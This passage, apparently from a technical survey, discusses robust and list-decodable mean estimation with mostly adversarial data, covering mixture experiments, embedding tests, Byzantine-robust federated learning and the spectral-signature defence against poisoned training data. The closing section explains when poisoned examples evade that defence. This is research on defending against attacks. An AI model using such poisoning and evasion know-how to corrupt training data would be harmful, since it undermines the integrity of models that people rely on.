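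Another experiment tested what happens when the lower bound α is far too small. It used 22,650 points, with two groups of 20% each, one of 4.5%, and about 56% bad points, which formed two fake clouds and uniform noise. As α fell from 0.2 to 0.02, the error for a 20% group next to a fake cloud stayed roughly constant with the new method but rose with plain list-decodable estimation. The new method's result agrees with the theory, in which a large group's error should not depend on α. The plain method's list also grew much more. For values of α above 0.045, neither method has a guarantee for the small group.

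These results are good evidence that using the structure of the mixture improves on plain list-decodable estimation. They give less reason to prefer the new method to DBSCAN, which is also much faster. One run of the experiment for one adversary took about five minutes on a 128-core cluster, mostly because of the internal list-decodable algorithm. The method also has seven parameters, and the researchers tuned them for these setups beforehand by comparing about 250 combinations. The implementation left out the final improvement for large groups, so the experiments did not test whether the method achieves the very small errors in the last row of the table.

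### Fake groups and split groups

A method that guarantees to find every real group sometimes has to report fake ones too, so its list may not satisfy someone who wants to know exactly which groups exist. In the experiment with three fake clouds around the smallest group, such a method has to report all four clouds. Each fake was only about 14 from the real group's mean, and real groups were at least 40 apart, so anyone who knew this separation could conclude that at most one of the four was real. But they couldn't tell from the data which one. Keeping only the largest cloud would have deleted the real group, which had 200 points while each fake had 400.

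An adversary can also split a real group, as in the attack from the section on resilience that used 10,000 honest points to build a second Gaussian cloud nearby. The same data could have come from a real group at the second location, with bad points making up the rest of the original group. Any way of assigning the 10,000 shared points to groups is wrong in one of the two cases. This is why the guarantee of Dmitriev and colleagues covers the means of the groups but not the assignment of every point.

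The user can limit the number of fake entries by choosing a larger α. With 12% bad points, raising α from 2% to 5% reduces the number of possible fake entries from six to two, but removes the guarantee for groups with less than 5% of the data. The user can instead take a few points known to belong to a particular group and pick out its entry with the same tournament as before. The other groups' entries do not interfere if their means are far enough away.

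## How far real data meet the assumptions

The guarantees for mostly bad data need a lower limit on α, honest points from one distribution with bounded covariance, about d/α data points, and measurements that the adversary did not shape. Direct tests of the algorithms in this setting are rare. The papers that introduced SIFT and the multifilter for bounded covariance contain no experiments, although Diakonikolas and colleagues call their multifilter "practically viable". Dmitriev and colleagues went up to 56% bad points in their experiments on mixtures, but only with artificial data. They do not consider the results conclusive for real data, where errors are hard to measure because the true means are usually unknown.

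Most of the evidence on real data comes from tests in which only a minority of the data is bad. These tests still show how the assumptions can fail, and some of the failures would be worse if most of the data were bad.

### The honest share is unknown

As with the groups in a mixture, nobody can estimate α from the data alone. Setting α too high can make the algorithm fail. If 1,000 of 10,000 points are honest and the user sets α to 0.3, the multifilter's minimum subset size of αn/2 is 1,500, so the algorithm would discard the honest points even after isolating them perfectly.

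Setting α too low is safer but makes the answer less useful. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the error rate under bounded covariance from 3.2σ to 10σ and lengthens the list from about 10 entries to about 100.

Dmitriev and colleagues avoid the larger error by trying many values of α, as in the inner stage of their mixture algorithm. With a lower limit of 0.01, this takes 33 runs and can produce on the order of 10,000 candidates. After pruning, the list has 1 + O((1 − α)/0.01) entries, and its error depends on the true α instead of the lower limit. For Gaussian data with a true α of 0.1, ignoring constants, the error is 1.5σ instead of 2.1σ, and the list has about 91 entries, compared with 10 if α were known. The longer list matters little when trusted points are available, because the tournament needs only about twice as many trusted points for 91 candidates as for 10.

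The lower limit has to come from outside the data. A cautious user could follow *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024), which allows for up to 99% bad data in one dimension. If the user can check individual points, a random audit gives a better limit. Finding 10 honest points among 100 would suggest that α is between about 5% and 18%, and those 10 could serve as the trusted points.

### The honest points are spread unevenly

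Any finite data set has bounded covariance for some σ, but the guarantee is useful only if σ is small enough. A randomly chosen honest point typically lies at a distance from μ equal to the square root of the total variance over all d directions. The rate σ/√α is smaller than this only if the direction of largest variance accounts for less than a fraction α of the total. If α = 0.1 and one direction has a tenth of the honest points' total variance, the theorem's guarantee is no better than that of a list of random points, even in 10,000 dimensions.

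Uneven spread caused problems in the tests that Anderson and Phillips (2025) report in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*. They used embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes to represent words or images. The honest data came from 400 sentences in which "field" means open land, and the bad data came from 400 in which it means an area of study. Four language models turned each use of the word into a vector with 384 to 768 coordinates. The task was to estimate the mean of the "land" vectors from 400 points when up to 45% of them were "study" vectors.

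The ordinary filter failed badly with all four models, and did worse than the plain average even when there were no bad points. A 2019 variant called quantum entropy scoring (QUE), which scores points along many directions together, came close to the average of the honest points. It did so again in a test with 1,000 image embeddings of cats and dogs. On 100 older word embeddings, QUE improved on the plain average but did not match the average of the honest points.

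The filter probably failed because its stopping rule assumes similar variance in every direction. For 400 points in 768 dimensions, the filter stops only when no direction has more than 8.3 times the average variance. A direction with a tenth of the total variance would have 77 times the average, so the filter would keep deleting honest points.

QUE used the same threshold and succeeded only because Anderson and Phillips also made it stop after deleting twice the assumed share of bad points. Without this limit, its error was much larger. The limit doesn't help when most of the data is bad, because twice the bad share is then more than the whole data set. One could use trusted points to estimate the honest variance in every direction, but this generally takes at least about as many trusted points as dimensions.

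Heavy tails did less harm. In a test on artificial heavy-tailed data with a minority of bad points, the filter and QUE both had smaller errors than the average of the honest points, though that average is itself a poor estimator for such data.

### The honest points form several groups

In another artificial test, the honest data consisted of three Gaussian groups of equal size. The filter's error rose markedly as the share of bad points grew, possibly because the filter deleted an entire honest group.

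Suppose 40% of the data is honest and divided equally among four groups. Setting α to 0.1 gives a list with an estimate of each group's mean, but the list may not contain an estimate of the mean of all the honest points together.

The other way is to treat all the honest points as one distribution with a larger σ. Two equal groups whose means are 20σ apart add 100σ² to the variance along the line between them. The standard deviation in that direction and the error bound both become about ten times as large.

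### There are fewer points than dimensions

*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* requires a constant times d/α data points. For image embeddings with 2,048 coordinates and α = 0.1, that is about 20,000 points if the constant is one, whereas the cat and dog test had 1,000.

With too few points, even clean data have large sample variance in some directions. For 500 points from a spherical Gaussian in 500 dimensions, the largest sample variance in any direction is about 4σ². When existing code for the filter is set to assume that 10% of the data is bad, it stops only once this value is below about 1.7σ², so it keeps deleting honest points until almost nothing is left.

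Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)²σ²,

which is about 6σ² in this case. The table shows the average error for Gaussian data in 500 dimensions with 10% bad points, in units of σ.

| Method | 500 points | 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| QUE, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
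| QUE, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |

The average of the honest points would have an error of about 1.05σ with 500 points and 1.67σ with 200, so the corrected methods removed nearly all the harm. With the original threshold, QUE was barely more accurate than a single random honest point, which is about 22σ from the mean.

A similar correction for mostly bad data would keep a filter from deleting everything, but the guarantee would be weak. With 100 honest Gaussian points among 1,000 in 10,000 dimensions, the largest variance of the honest sample is about 121σ². The error bound from the proof with disjoint groups, 4σ/√α, therefore grows by a factor of 11, from 12.6σ to 139σ. This is worse than the error of about 100σ achieved by picking data points at random.

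### Training with many bad participants

The shortage of data is most severe in federated learning, where n is the number of participants and d is the number of model parameters. For a small network with 100,000 parameters and α = 0.1, the condition n ≥ d/α requires a million participants.

Much recent work still assumes an honest majority. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) assumes that fewer than half of the participants misbehave, and *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) states that robust training is generally not feasible otherwise. That limit applies to methods that return a single model without trusted data. *LiD-FL* (2024) proposes list-decodable federated learning, which uses a list of candidate models instead of a single one.

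A dishonest majority is a realistic concern because attackers can control many devices or accounts. *FedGuard* (2025) cites an estimate that more than 90% of registered accounts on some mobile operating systems may be compromised. It also warns that defences struggle when participants' data differ greatly or when several kinds of attack occur together.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted data held by the server to tolerate any number of attackers, as long as one participant is honest. In each round, the server measures the loss of every submitted model on this data, splits the models into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and averages the low-loss models.

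The argument for robustness starts with a simpler rule that keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the trusted data. Even if an attacker submitted this model, it does at least as well on that data as the best honest model. If the loss on the trusted data is within δ of the true loss for every model, the chosen model's true loss is at most 2δ above that of the best honest model. This argument does not cover averaging a group of models, which may include bad ones.

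The experiment tested the method with ten participants, five of whom began attacking in round 15 of 50, so it did not test a majority of attackers. The attackers either trained on wrong labels or reversed their updates. The table gives the average accuracy on two image collections after the attacks began.

| Method | CIFAR-10, wrong labels | CIFAR-10, reversed updates | MNIST, wrong labels | MNIST, reversed updates |
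|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on trusted data | 64.9% | 65.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Plain average | 31.8% | 1.9% | 36.7% | 9.8% |
| Median of each coordinate | 33.2% | 2.3% | 41.3% | 10.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 65.1% | 65.5% | 49.8% | 98.3% |

Multi-Krum averages the updates most similar to their neighbours, and the researchers told it how many attackers there were. It did as well as the new method on CIFAR-10, so the paper's claim that the new method is consistently better is too strong. On MNIST with wrong labels, Multi-Krum failed because the bad updates could resemble each other more than the honest ones did.

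The server in this experiment had far more than a handful of trusted points, with about 5,000 labelled images for CIFAR-10 and 4,000 for MNIST, roughly as many as each participant. The experiment did not include a model trained on these images alone, so it does not show how much the participants' updates added. The attackers also acted independently, and every participant's data came from the same distribution. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* notes that telling honest participants from attackers becomes infeasible if the honest participants' data can differ arbitrarily.

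### Poisoned training data

An adversary can also poison a training set by adding examples that teach a model the wrong behaviour. In image classification, the raw pixels are a poor place to look for such examples, because images with very different meanings can have similar average pixels. In 2018, Tran, Li and Madry proposed the spectral-signature defence, which looks at the network's internal representations instead:

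1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For all examples with the same label, collect the vectors that a late layer of the network computes, and subtract their average.
3. Find the top singular direction of these vectors, which is the direction of largest variance, and score each example by its squared position along it.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train the network again.

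This is essentially one round of the filter used when a minority of the data is bad. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the added poisoned examples amounted to 5% or 10% of the examples with the targeted label.

Like the filter, the defence depends on this low share of poisoned examples. If half of the examples with a label are poisoned, the clean and poisoned ones can get the same scores, and if most are poisoned, the defence can remove the clean ones.

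Bad examples can be a small share of the whole training set and still be a majority within one label. If an adversary adds 2,000 examples to a million, they make up only 0.2% of the total. But if the targeted label has just 500 clean examples, 80% of the examples with that label are bad. A list-decodable algorithm could in principle find both clusters, and a few verified images could identify the clean one. With 2,048 coordinates and α = 0.2, however, the theory requires about 10,000 examples, and this label has only 2,500.

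Even when the poison is a small minority, the defence assumes that clean and poisoned examples have different representations. In their MIT notes, Bahng and Zhang explain that the defence can fail if the poison distorts the representations the network learns, because the two kinds of example may then be geometrically indistinguishable.

The theorems for robust mean estimation assume that the adversary cannot move the honest points. They do not cover vectors computed by a network trained on the poisoned data, because the adversary can influence the vector of every clean example through that training. Even if 99% of the examples are clean, there may be no honest points in the sense the theorems require.

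If the poisoned vectors coincide with the clean ones, they barely shift the average, and the filter has nothing to detect. The estimated mean may be accurate, but the model can still learn the wrong behaviour.

One possible remedy is to compute the vectors with a network trained on separate, trusted data. The adversary then cannot change the vectors of clean examples, but poisoned examples may still go undetected if that network ignores the features that make them harmful. Bahng and Zhang describe defending against attacks on the representations as an open problem.
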